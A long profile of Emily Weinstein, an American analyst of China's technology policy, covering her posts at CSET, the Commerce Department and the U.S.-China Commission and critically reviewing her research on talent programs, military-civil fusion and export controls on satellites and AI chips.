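# Emily Weinstein: her career and her work on China's technology policy

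## Who is Emily Weinstein, and what posts has she held?

Emily S. Weinstein is an American analyst of China's science and technology system. She directs the Technology and Innovation team at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China. Before that, she worked at the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, and earlier at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Most of her published research dates from her time at CSET, roughly 2020 to 2023.

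Two terms recur in that research. An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or knowledge to certain countries, users or uses. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's policy of making civilian research, firms and universities serve military development, and making military work serve civilian development. This policy makes export controls harder to apply because a Chinese university that buys an American instrument for civilian work may also do research for the military.

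### From Michigan to CSET

Weinstein took her bachelor's degree at the University of Michigan, in Asian studies, and her master's at Georgetown, in security studies. Her public biographies don't give the year of either degree. She then studied Chinese domestic and foreign policy as an analyst at Pointe Bello, a strategic intelligence firm, according to *Emily Weinstein*, a short biography the USCC published when she testified before it in March 2021.

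Outside her job, she contributed to two projects of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. The China Defence Universities Tracker is a database of Chinese universities and their links to the military and security services. "Uyghurs for sale", a March 2020 report, examined the transfer of Uyghur workers from Xinjiang to factories that supplied global brands. The biography gives no detail of her role in either. By then she was also writing short pieces for specialist outlets such as the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* and the *Global Taiwan Brief*.

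She was probably at CSET by the second half of 2020. A report on Chinese reactions to a White House proclamation of 29 May 2020 is among the oldest entries on her CSET alumni page, *Emily S. Weinstein*. The proclamation barred graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support military-civil fusion. Another early entry is a November 2020 tracker of Chinese talent programs, the party and state schemes that recruit Chinese or foreign researchers to serve national goals.

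Her first title at CSET was research analyst, with a focus on Chinese innovation and domestic science policy. She still held it on 12 May 2021, when the online magazine ChinaFile last updated its biography, *Emily Weinstein*. By 3 August 2022, when she testified before the Commission a second time, she had become a research fellow. The witness biography for that hearing, also titled USCC's *Emily Weinstein*, says she was working on American competitiveness in AI and on technology competition with China, and that she had researched China's science system, talent flows and technology transfer in her "previous role".

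Weinstein's promotion coincided with a change of subject, from how China acquires technology to what the United States should do about it. In her 2022 testimony, she told the commissioners that she led CSET's research on national competitiveness. She divided that work into a "promote" side and a "protect" side, which included export controls, and said she thought it impossible to compete unless the two worked together. The hearing was about export controls, at the Commission's request.

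During these years she also held two nonresident fellowships, which think tanks offer to experts employed elsewhere. One was at the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub. The Atlantic Council's *Emily Weinstein*, a log of her press appearances, has an entry from March 2022 and identifies her as a fellow of the hub on 5 July 2022. The latest event that the Atlantic Council lists for her was on 27 June 2023, and it now describes the fellowship in the past tense. The other fellowship was at the National Bureau of Asian Research, which publishes research on Asian affairs for American policymakers. She already had that post when she testified in August 2022 and still had it on 12 December, when Nelson (2022) interviewed her for the institute in *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*.

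### The move to the Commerce Department

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the U.S. Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. It decides which products need a licence and which foreign companies face special restrictions. In April 2026 Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, told a USCC hearing on Chinese data strategy (*Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026) that BIS is responsible for intercepting smuggled AI chips and has historically had too little money to do it.

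The under secretary who runs BIS answers to the secretary of commerce, whose job includes promoting American business abroad. Leland Miller, one of the commissioners, argued in a podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, that this gives the secretary a reason to avoid tough controls. His fellow commissioner Mike Kuiken added that BIS could ask the intelligence agencies for information but was not integrated into their work, and that no agency devoted resources to its needs. Both men are critics of the system who favour reorganising it, though Lohn's complaint about money is consistent with their account.

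Weinstein was still an outside commentator in October 2022, when BIS issued the controls on China's semiconductor industry that first made the bureau widely known. Her interview with Nelson two months later was about those controls.

She entered government on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets universities and similar institutions lend staff to federal agencies for a limited time. CSET lists her last CSET position as "Commerce Department Fellow" and describes her as a "Senior Advisor (IPA)" in the office of the under secretary who heads BIS. The Commission's current biography, USCC's *Emily Weinstein*, calls her a "Senior Policy Advisor" at BIS and adds a second posting in the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, which drafts rules and handles licence applications. It is not public which office she worked in first or whether she stayed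 on loan throughout.

The dates of her time at Commerce are also uncertain. In the autumn of 2023, she and a CSET colleague, Ngor Luong, signed a comment to the Treasury Department on its plans to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. CSET presented both as its researchers, so she probably moved to Commerce after that. It is harder to tell when she left. CSET's page still lists her at Commerce, as does *Emily Weinstein*, her profile at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank where she once spoke. The Commission's biography supersedes both. It was online on 28 May 2026, so she had left BIS by then.

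BIS issued two large sets of chip rules during the period when she likely served. The first, in December 2024, restricted sales to China of additional chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips. The second, in January 2025, covered the distribution of AI chips across most of the world, and the Trump administration moved to rescind it that May. Public sources do not show which of these rules, if any, she worked on. BIS issues rules under its own name, without advisers' signatures.

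### The Commission

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that legislators approved closer trade but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. The Commission must monitor, investigate and report on "the national security implications of the bilateral trade and economic relationship". It belongs to the legislative branch and can only advise Congress, including on the binding rules written by the agency Weinstein left to join it.

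Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint USCC's members. USCC's *Commission Members* lists terms ending in December of 2026 or 2027. Ten people served in the 2026 cycle, with Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense, as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. The commission usually holds about six public hearings a year, each with a Republican and a Democrat as co-chairs, and then publishes a long report. For USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), the commissioners, twelve at the time, heard 50 witnesses and voted unanimously for 28 recommendations, marking ten as the most important. The 2026 report, published on 18 November, has 30 recommendations, again with ten priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language news story *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

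According to Miller, the commissioners drive the agenda, while the staff do the research and commonly push back when they think the evidence does not support a claim. A team director therefore has some say over what a chapter asserts. The recommendations, however, belong to the commissioners, who vote on them. In 2025, for instance, they recommended a new agency to bring export controls, sanctions and similar tools together, which would change the standing of BIS considerably. It would be wrong to read such a proposal as Weinstein's opinion, and this one seems to predate her arrival anyway.

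She appears to have joined between November 2025 and May 2026. The staff list in the 2025 report, dated 18 November 2025, does not include her among its nineteen names. It also shows only two research teams, one for economics and trade and one for security and foreign affairs, so her Technology and Innovation team appears to be new, and she may be its first director. She still held the post on 24 November 2026, when USCC's *Commission Staff* listed her.

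Judging by the staff list, Weinstein's team is small. The only analyst listed with it, Eric Omorogieva, splits his time between her team and the economists. The only other former BIS official on the list is Mike Castellano, the executive director, who came in May 2024 from the Office of the Under Secretary, one of the two offices where Weinstein served.

The Commission does not define the team's field beyond its name, but its output in 2026 gives a fair idea. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has two chapters on China's technology ambitions. One covers how China collects and exploits data, the subject of the April hearing. The other, labelled "Part One", covers the "AI stack", the layers of technology from silicon wafers up to trained models. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), published a month before the report, explains the vocabulary. Technology was also on the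 agenda when commissioners travelled to China in July. On their return, USCC announced that they had failed to get many of the meetings they wanted, including some with leading Chinese technology companies.

Weinstein's share of this work can only be guessed from her job title. The web page for the 2026 report does not credit any staff, and at the April hearing Commissioner Chris Slevin thanked the staff as a group for their preparation. She has moved from an institution where researchers sign what they write to two where they mostly do not, so there is less public record of her later work.

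Weinstein's public biographies list no post at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Commission's Hoover fellow is Kuiken, a Distinguished Visiting Fellow there.

### Ngor Luong and other co-authors

Ngor Luong signed the Treasury comment with Weinstein and co-wrote a study with her on American investors in Chinese AI companies. Luong has the same Georgetown master's degree as Weinstein and a BA in international politics and economics from Middlebury College. She first worked at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, on China's industrial policy and 5G networks. By February 2024, the date of her witness biography, USCC's *Ngor Luong* (2024), she was a senior research analyst at CSET and, like Weinstein, had testified before the Commission, in her case about Chinese investment in military uses of AI.

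Like Weinstein, Luong went from CSET into a government department. CSET's *Ngor Luong* lists her as its "State Department Fellow", and a later biography, USCC's *Ngor Luong*, places her in the department's Office of the Chief Economist, where she advised on China's economy, trade and emerging technologies. She then became a senior policy analyst on the Commission's Economics and Trade team, where she was working by September 2025, before Weinstein joined the Commission. Her latest dated work there is USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper dated 23 March, which argues that China's openly released AI models and its dominance in manufacturing reinforce each other. She was no longer on the staff list by 24 November. She and Weinstein may have been colleagues again for some months in 2026, or Luong may have left shortly before Weinstein arrived.

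Weinstein had three other important co-authors. She and Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow research analyst at CSET, wrote in *Foreign Policy* about the resources central to the competition with China. She and Tim Hwang, a writer and researcher on technology policy, produced CSET's 2022 study of "decoupling", the use of policy to separate the American and Chinese economies. Kevin Wolf, whom CSET lists as a nonresident senior fellow, joined her in arguing for a new export control regime among allies. Wolf had been assistant secretary of commerce for export administration under President Obama, and so had run one of the two BIS offices in which Weinstein later served.

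## What did she find about Chinese talent programs and military-civil fusion?

Weinstein built most of these studies from documents that Chinese institutions publish about themselves, such as recruitment notices, association websites, university employment reports and embassy bulletins. She and her co-authors read them in Chinese, counted what was in them and sometimes compared them with the English versions. This approach is good for learning what the Chinese government wants and whom it approaches, but weaker for learning what China obtained.

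### Talent programs

In CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker*, published in November 2020, Weinstein catalogued 43 national programs using ministry websites, state media and university pages. She had also found more than 200 programs below the national level. For each national program, she looked for the body in charge, the starting year, the number of people sought, the citizenship and residency rules, and the benefits offered. Some entries have gaps, and she did not assess how well the programs worked.

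At the time, American officials were mostly worried about one program, the Thousand Talents Plan. In CSET's *Mapping China's Sprawling Efforts to Recruit Scientists*, an article she wrote for the news site Defense One, Weinstein called it "merely a tiny piece of a larger strategy". She also warned that English readers could misunderstand the programs' names, in which "overseas" often means the Chinese diaspora, while "foreign" means people who are not Chinese citizens. Under the Spring Light program, doctoral students and academics can keep their positions abroad as long as they pass new information or technology to China, so anyone looking only for scientists who had moved to China would miss them.

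The number of programs is a poor measure of the harm they do, since a small city scheme counts as much toward the total as Thousand Talents. Weinstein cited an estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs the United States between $225 billion and $600 billion a year, but she gave no figure for the share that passes through talent programs.

The talent programs' original purpose is also debatable. Zweig and Kang (2020) argue that Li Yuanchao, a reformist party leader, created Thousand Talents in 2008 to reverse China's brain drain, not to steal American technology. They say the trouble began in 2010, when the program let participants hold posts in China and abroad at the same time. Their account supports Weinstein's attention to residency rules and suggests judging a program by its terms rather than its label.

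### Associations of Chinese professionals abroad

Scientists can also help China without joining any program. Fedasiuk and Weinstein (2020), in *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China*, studied 208 associations of Chinese professionals outside China. They took most of the names from two federations and from the contact list of a state recruitment plan, then searched each association's "About Us" page for keywords. By their count, 126 associations (61 percent) advertised that they transferred technology to China. Of these, 102 offered exchanges of technical information, 67 offered to bring scientists to China and 27 mentioned talent programs, with some overlap. Fewer than a third were in the United States.

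They estimated that the 126 associations had about 145,000 members. They confirmed 123,440 members from 55 websites and assumed that the other 71 associations had 350 members each, the median.

On its Chinese site, the Canada-China Sci-Tech Alliance wrote that it often led company and expert delegations to China, that it received Chinese local officials in Canada, and that many key members had won places in Thousand Talents. Its English site left all this out. Fedasiuk and Weinstein compared the Chinese and English sites of 53 associations and found 20 where the English differed in substance. Nineteen of these were among the 41 associations that mentioned technology transfer, and all 19 mentioned it only in Chinese. The sites differed for only one of the 12 associations that did not mention transfer. Chance would produce a gap this large between the two groups less than 2 percent of the time.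 Fedasiuk and Weinstein concluded that some associations deliberately tell Chinese and English readers different things, though they allowed that old pages and hasty translation could explain some cases.

That is a fair reading, but the counts are not quite consistent. In the main comparison, Fedasiuk and Weinstein count 19 associations that mentioned transfer only in Chinese, but they give 26 in a footnote and do not explain the difference. The keywords are a bigger problem. They include "exchange and cooperation" and "Overseas Chinese", which almost any diaspora association might use, so 61 percent is probably too high. The sample also leans towards associations that already had some contact with Chinese official bodies.

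Fedasiuk and Weinstein wrote that some associations are independent, while the party or state co-opted or founded others, and that public information rarely shows which are which. They were also cautious about what membership implies, since members may not know what their association advertises. Party and state bodies had praised 43 percent of the associations that advertised technology transfer, compared with 29 percent of the rest, but praise is evidence of approval, not control.

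### The diplomats' wish list

China also has more than 140 science and technology diplomats in its embassies and consulates whose job is to find foreign technology. The science ministry asks Chinese companies and institutes what they lack, and the diplomats look for foreign partners who could supply it. They publish the results in a monthly bulletin of "international technological cooperation opportunities".

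In *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (2021), Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi examined all 642 projects in the bulletins from 2015 to 2020. These involved 335 companies, universities, laboratories and individuals in 37 countries. About half the projects concerned biotechnology or AI. Russia had the most, with 112, followed by the United States with 77. The Houston consulate had filed 89 percent of the American projects before it closed in July 2020. Because American allies hosted more than 70 percent of the projects, the three researchers argued that Washington needed to coordinate its response with those allies.

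A 2018 report from Houston sets out terms for a joint venture with Carmell Therapeutics, an American biotechnology company. The venture would run clinical trials and production in China and own all of Carmell's intellectual property there. Fedasiuk and colleagues linked these terms to complaints from Western companies that China forces them to share technology. The terms alone do not show that Carmell was forced, since a young company may willingly trade its Chinese rights for money.

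To see whether the diplomats got results, the researchers picked 30 companies at random from the 2015 and 2016 reports. Fourteen had worked with a Chinese partner or otherwise exposed their technology, eight had not, and there was too little information to tell for the other eight. The researchers called the diplomats "largely successful", but this evidence is too weak to support that conclusion.

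The 14 cases vary in strength. In one of the strong ones, the Houston consulate recommended Drylet, a wastewater company, in September 2016, and Drylet signed an agreement with a Nanjing utilities group in November 2017. Among the weak ones, an Austrian company is listed because it showed an aircraft concept in Shanghai in 2012, more than three years before the diplomats' report, and a British sensor company because a software developer took an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. Only six of the 14 cases include a deal, dated after the report, with a Chinese or part-Chinese partner or investor. There is no comparison with companies the diplomats never mentioned, so even those six deals might have happened anyway. The bulletins are much better evidence of demand, and Fedasiuk and colleagues advised treating the list as "a signal of intent, not capability".

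### Universities and laboratories

American policymakers also feared that Chinese students would train in the United States and then go home to build weapons. Fedasiuk and Weinstein collected 2019 employment data on graduates of 45 elite Chinese universities for *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, a December 2020 CSET study. State-owned defence companies directly hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of those universities. Three quarters of these hires came from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that China's industry ministry administers.

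This gives a government that wants to screen students a short list to start with, though most civilian universities also had some connection to the defence industry. Thirteen American companies, including Google, Intel and Microsoft, had set up training programs at the Seven Sons in 2018 and 2019. CSET corrected the study in March 2024 because it had misidentified the government body that oversees the Seven Sons.

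Weinstein later called this hiring an example of military-civil fusion. That description is doubtful for most of the 6,000, since the Seven Sons have long supplied the military. The quarter who came from other universities are better evidence that the civilian and military systems are merging.

Her other studies of Chinese institutions are more descriptive. According to CSET, she and three colleagues surveyed public AI papers by researchers in China's police and armed forces in March 2021. A June 2022 report and map cover the State Key Laboratories, which do basic and applied research, train Chinese and foreign scientists, and are meant to make China less dependent on foreign technology. The newest study on her CSET page examines how the Chinese Academy of Sciences works and what it contributes to Beijing's science goals.

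### Her testimony of March 2021

Weinstein drew much of this together on 19 March 2021, when she spoke about how China carries out military-civil fusion at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing *U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex* (2021). Her most distinctive material concerned university-owned companies.

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Weinstein (2021) said that Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, had ten wholly owned subsidiaries under its holding company. BIS had added one of them to the Entity List of restricted foreign parties in August 2020 for acquiring American goods to support military programs. Tsinghua, a civilian university, owned a holding company whose subsidiary Tongfang linked university research to defence production. One Tongfang unit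 made naval, satellite navigation and chemical defence equipment and paid no value-added tax on its military sales. Weinstein acknowledged that American universities such as MIT also invest in companies, but thought the comparison misleading because Chinese universities answer to the party far more than American ones answer to Washington.

Her account of talent covered students who never leave China. A national defence scholarship supports 2,000 of them a year with 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) each per academic year. Applicants must support the leadership of the Communist Party, and recipients must work in the defence industry for at least five years after graduating. Because these students stay in China, American visa rules and university policies could not affect the scheme.

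She said military-civil fusion "is a process, and remains far from completion", citing a Chinese estimate that only 15 percent of defence technologies reach commercial use, against 50 to 60 percent in developed countries. She advised Washington to stop trying to cripple or change the Chinese system and to improve its own.

Weinstein recommended a working group across government to keep agencies informed about military-civil fusion. She opposed a single official definition because she thought it would stop each department from dealing with fusion in its own field. She also called for a public collection of Chinese-language background material on potential partners for universities and companies, Chinese-language experts at the Securities and Exchange Commission and its accounting oversight board, and better auditing of supply chains.

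She knew that information would not solve everything. According to China's education ministry, the American chip-design company Synopsys had hosted a training session at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. A company should be able to see the problem there without a translator. In such cases, she said, the information would help distinguish those who did not know from those who chose not to look.

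### How far has fusion gone?

Two months before the hearing, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai had argued that Washington misunderstood military-civil fusion. Their paper *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accused American officials of treating an ambition as if it had already been achieved. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did any defence work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Chinese leaders had wanted closer ties between the military and civilian sectors since at least the early 1980s, so Kania and Laskai saw Xi Jinping's campaign as a sign that little had changed.

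Contrary to claims by Mike Pence and Mike Pompeo, then vice president and secretary of state, Kania and Laskai also found no Chinese law that forces companies to share technology with the military. They accepted that the party can coerce a company without such a law, but argued that an army cannot get complex weapons by threatening thousands of suppliers one at a time. Companies can also stall. When regulators demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it gave them paper printouts.

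Weinstein answered in Foreign Policy's *Don’t Underestimate China’s Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*. She wrote that civilian organizations across China were already supporting the military, and that if this was the incomplete version, "a successful one could be catastrophic for the United States and its allies". One of her examples was a former CIA official's remark that Tencent, the internet company, helps China's security services whenever they need it. That example does little to answer Kania and Laskai, who had already accepted that the state can get help from a particular company when it insists, but doubted that it could build lasting cooperation that way.

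Weinstein and the pair of Kania and Laskai agreed on more of the facts than the titles suggest. Both sides described fusion as unfinished and blamed slow procurement and burdensome licensing, and Weinstein cited Kania and Laskai's paper in her testimony. Kania and Laskai saw the slow progress as another round in a long history of disappointment, while Weinstein saw it as movement in the direction Beijing wanted. She cited Chinese military figures showing that the number of private companies qualified for defence contracts had grown from just over 500 in 2013 to more than 2,300. Both interpretations can be right, because 2,300 companies may still be a very small part of China's private technology sector.

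Kania and Laskai also feared that general suspicion of Chinese researchers would damage American science and miss the real threats, while Weinstein worried more about complacency. All three took part in a ChinaFile discussion on 22 May 2021 about how the United States should respond. Its introduction, which appears in RealClearWorld's *Responding to China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2021), describes fusion in terms both sides could accept, as a decades-old goal that Xi has expanded and accelerated.

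More recent work tends to support Weinstein's view of where military-civil fusion was heading. In October 2025, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul of CSET argued in *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military*, an article for *Foreign Policy*, that China was rapidly bringing civilian technology into its armed forces. That does not mean the claims made in 2020 were correct. Kania and Laskai had themselves expected drones, robotics and small satellites to be among the areas where fusion might work.

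### Visas and the China Initiative

The dispute had practical consequences because the Trump administration had already written fusion into visa policy. Its proclamation of May 2020 did not make clear which organisations counted as supporting fusion, and therefore which Chinese students and researchers were barred. In a study CSET published in early 2021, Weinstein and her colleagues considered several ways the government might apply the rule and estimated that it could keep between 3,000 and 5,000 Chinese students a year out of American graduate programs. In a sharper criticism published by CNAS, Kania and Laskai objected that the proclamation defined fusion as the acquisition of foreign technology, which is a different problem and needs different remedies.

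Weinstein was more openly critical of the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Many of the academics it charged were accused of hiding Chinese funding or positions, not of spying. The best known was Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department and had large grants from the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health. According to the China Research Center, prosecutors charged him in 2020 with lying about a three-year Thousand Talents contract with a university in Wuhan. A jury convicted him in December 2021. But a judge had acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee that September, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022.

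Civil rights groups and many scientists accused the department of ethnic profiling. Most of the academics charged were of Chinese descent, though Lieber is not, and critics said investigators treated ordinary collaboration as suspicious when the scientist had a Chinese name.

Weinstein approached the problem as one of security and competition. In a mid-2021 Lawfare article with Ainikki Riikonen of the Center for a New American Security, she argued that the Initiative was counterproductive for American innovation and suggested other ways to protect research. According to CSET, she later called on the department, in a solo *Foreign Policy* article, to define the Initiative's mission clearly. That was a milder demand, since a better-defined program could have continued. Her own research helps explain the concern about innovation. In the associations study, Fedasiuk and Weinstein had noted that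 nearly 90 percent of Chinese graduates of American doctoral programs in AI were still in the United States five years later. A policy that frightened such graduates away would help Beijing recruit them.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no bias in the cases but accepted that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful impression of bias. Weinstein called for an "olive branch" to academics. According to CSET, she and Fedasiuk had recommended disclosure of foreign funding, risk assessments and limits on access to sensitive research. Universities have to carry out most of that work, which gave her a practical reason for the appeal.

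### Research security in 2026

Policy has since moved from prosecution towards conditions on funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required federal research agencies to bar people in "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from the projects they fund. Much of the debate now is about whether such rules are broad enough.

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reviewed Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese military connections. The committee's investigators described a "pervasive and deeply troubling pattern" of collaboration, often with organisations already on American government lists. They also complained that the Pentagon had listed only a few of China's known talent programs and defence laboratories, according to The Washington Times (2025). Weinstein had made much the same point about the focus on Thousand Talents five years earlier.

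Universities usually defend such work as fundamental research that they intend to publish openly. In *From Ph.D. to PLA*, the House Select Committee on the CCP rejected that defence, arguing that China's fusion system can turn even basic findings into weapons. This argument assumes that fusion works in practice, an assumption Kania and Laskai had warned against. If the argument holds for all open science, almost no collaboration is safe.

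The subject was still before Congress in March 2026, when a Senate committee took testimony on foreign influence in universities, including Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Transparency and Trust* (2026). A month earlier, CRSI (2026), a research-security group, had used a narrower test. It searched scientific papers from January 2019 to July 2025 for American work with laboratories that China itself designates as defence laboratories, and added up the federal money involved. CRSI conceded that separating these from the many other Chinese laboratories that do defence research "may, in practice, be a semantic exercise". Fedasiuk and Weinstein had faced the same difficulty in 2020, when they found defence ties at most of China's civilian universities.

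## What export controls has she argued for?

Weinstein published most of her work on export controls in 2022 and 2023. In it she argued that controls can delay China's progress in a technology but cannot prevent it, and that the United States gains little in the long run by acting alone.

### The satellite case

In their July 2022 CSET study, *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, Hwang and Weinstein use the history of American satellite controls to examine how far export controls have slowed a rival in an emerging technology, and what makes them more or less effective. The United States had restricted satellites for decades, long enough for the effects to be visible.

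In 1999, American officials moved satellites, including commercial ones, from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's Munitions List because they feared that satellite technology was helping China build missiles. Congress also barred Chinese rockets from launching satellites with American components, according to Pollpeter (2023), who testified to the Commission about China's space program.

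In her August 2022 testimony, Weinstein said that the government had "inadvertently destroyed" the competitiveness of the American satellite industry. She said that the American share of worldwide satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, and cited a BIS estimate that export controls cost the industry between $988 million and $2 billion in foreign sales from 2009 to 2012. The market-share figures don't quite prove her claim, since they start four years before the rule changed and other causes may have contributed. The BIS estimate is better evidence because it is meant to isolate the effect of the controls. The government itself had doubts by 2012, when the Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* identified two types of satellite that were not purely military and should come off the Munitions List.

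Pollpeter says China became a world leader in space technology despite the restrictions, through a policy of self-reliance dating from 1956 and a good deal of foreign help. Weinstein made the same point to the commissioners, citing a 2020 report she had co-written for the Commission.

Recent figures are more favorable to the United States. China accounted for 28 percent of the world's rocket launches in 2025 but only 8 percent of the satellites, according to *How Innovative Is China’s Space Industry?* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The United States put up 3,720 payloads that year, many of them for SpaceX's Starlink network, while China put up 371. *A Match Made Under Heaven*, by CSIS, another Washington think tank, attributes the American lead to reusable rockets, not to anything Washington withheld from China. That fits Weinstein's belief that export controls need to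 be combined with "run faster" policies at home.

Hwang and Weinstein concluded that the satellite controls had worked for a time. Controls are strongest when a technology is new and made in only a few places, and they weaken as it becomes a commodity with many suppliers. A determined rival will eventually get the technology, but controls can affect when. In testimony a month later, Weinstein cited the satellite controls as a warning, saying that they were unilateral, hurt American companies and failed in their purpose. Both descriptions can be right, because the controls may have gained time even though they didn't deny China the technology for good. It's impossible to say how much time, because nobody knows how fast China would have moved without them.

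For AI, the two researchers thought even a temporary delay could be valuable but considered decoupling a "fundamentally limited" way to achieve it. Their point about suppliers suggests treating chips differently from the rest of AI, because a trained AI model is a file that can be copied, while chipmaking machines are harder to reproduce. In her testimony, Weinstein described the machines that print circuits onto chips, a field led by the Dutch company ASML. The head of a Chinese competitor had told a state newspaper that his company could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints.

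### A fifth export control regime

In May 2022, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) proposed a fifth group through which governments would coordinate their export controls. The four existing groups are voluntary. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime cover nuclear and missile technology, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. The proposal appeared in the trade journal *WorldECR* under the title "COCOM's daughter?", a reference to the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Weinstein made the case again in July in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Making War More Difficult to Wage* (2022), and in August before the Commission.

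Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February had created the opportunity. Thirty-eight governments, by Weinstein's count, joined in controls that went well beyond weapons technology. She told the commissioners that the value of American exports in the newly controlled categories had fallen by 95.9 percent compared with the same months of 2021. The figure came from the head of BIS. It mostly shows that American companies obeyed a rule under which BIS refused nearly all licences, and is little evidence of what Russia could buy elsewhere. A White House statement that two large Russian tank plants had stopped work for lack of foreign parts is more direct evidence of the controls' effect on Russia, though the White House had a strong interest in publicising it.

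Weinstein argued that the existing groups could not turn this response into a lasting system, partly because of their membership. Russia was in three of the four and chaired the missile group that year. The groups decide by consensus, so Russia could block changes to the control lists as well as its own expulsion. China belonged to the nuclear group, and Weinstein expected it to become disruptive there as tensions grew.

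Their mandates were also too narrow. Each group agrees on lists of goods that matter for weapons, and most allies' laws let them control little beyond those lists. An ally usually could not block the sale of an unlisted product on the basis of who was buying it, unless the case involved weapons of mass destruction or an arms embargo. Wassenaar's founding document rules out targeting "any state or group of states". Weinstein therefore wanted allies to have end-user controls, which restrict sales based on who receives a product rather than what it is. Her reasons included military-civil fusion and repression. In *Foreign Affairs* she mentioned smart doorbells and intelligent traffic cameras, which no government would want to ban outright but some buyers use for surveillance.

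Wolf and Weinstein wanted the new regime to deal with four things:

- China's pursuit of economic dominance in key technologies, where it threatens national security
- the resilience of allied supply chains
- the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights
- Chinese and Russian military-civil fusion

They would have kept the four older groups for their original work.

The members would be "techno-democracies", advanced producers with shared democratic values. The *WorldECR* article left open which countries should come first. In her testimony, Weinstein pointed to the 38 governments already acting against Russia and insisted on including Taiwan, home of the world's largest chipmaker. Members would first record in a joint document what they had already agreed to do about Russia, then write a charter. The first new control would probably cover unlisted goods going to military users in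 countries under arms embargoes, including China. Members would have to change their laws, hire more technical experts and align their licensing. In return, they would trade more freely with one another, and Washington would exempt them from most of the American rules that apply in other countries.

Weinstein and her co-author said the regime must not become a tool of protectionism, but admitted that it would be difficult to tell a security measure from a trade measure when the threat was economic. Weinstein hoped to build on the allies' agreement over Russia, but that agreement had come from a crisis with no counterpart in China's case, and she conceded in her testimony that allies were unlikely to treat China the same way unless it invaded Taiwan. China was also more self-sufficient than Russia and far more important to global supply chains.

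Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno draw a gloomier conclusion from the history of COCOM in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). They argue that such regimes tend to expand, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect. COCOM did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. In 1987, American intelligence analysts found highly advanced propeller designs on Soviet submarines. COCOM also caused quarrels that disrupted American alliances, even though conditions for cooperation were better then than they are now. They add that China is better at getting around controls than the Soviet Union was.

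Leaks do not defeat Weinstein's case, because she wanted export controls only to impose "strategic delay". The argument about expansion is more serious, because her regime would have started with four broad purposes, two of them largely economic, and members with large sales to China could have objected to each one.

American policy soon became more ambitious than her proposals. In September 2022, according to China-US Focus, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States should keep adversaries "as far back as possible" in certain foundational technologies. The United States imposed controls on China's chip industry that October. In February 2023, Wolf was still urging the Senate to support a new regime (Wolf 2023).

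### Renting chips through the cloud

The October 2022 controls stopped companies from shipping the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. In 2023 Weinstein and colleagues at CSET and CNAS examined two ways to restrict this. The first part of their study, CSET's May paper *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, considered a limit on renting advanced chips to any user in China. The second, published soon afterwards, considered denying all cloud services to users connected with China's military, security or intelligence services.

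They began with a gap in the law. The export regulations cover goods, software and technology, but BIS had decided that cloud computing is a service and that the customer, not the cloud company, is the exporter. Controls on particular items, uses or users therefore did not apply to renting a chip. A Chinese cloud company could even buy restricted chips for a data centre in Virginia, since the chips never left the United States.

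The only legal tool left was a set of controls on what "U.S. persons" do. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies, and anyone in the United States. BIS can forbid them to knowingly support certain activities abroad. To restrict advanced chips for every user in China, BIS would have had to extend these controls to people who sell cloud services. According to the study, BIS "arguably" had the authority to do so.

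For the second option, the answer depended on the seller and the customer. The example was a French cloud company with a data centre in Indonesia. If no U.S. person took part in a sale to a Chinese customer, Washington could do nothing. If one did, and knew that the customer was a military intelligence unit or was working on weapons of mass destruction, existing rules applied. If the customer was some other part of the military or the security services, BIS could act under a law Congress passed in December 2022, but it had not yet written the rule. This option would have covered ordinary chips as well as advanced ones.

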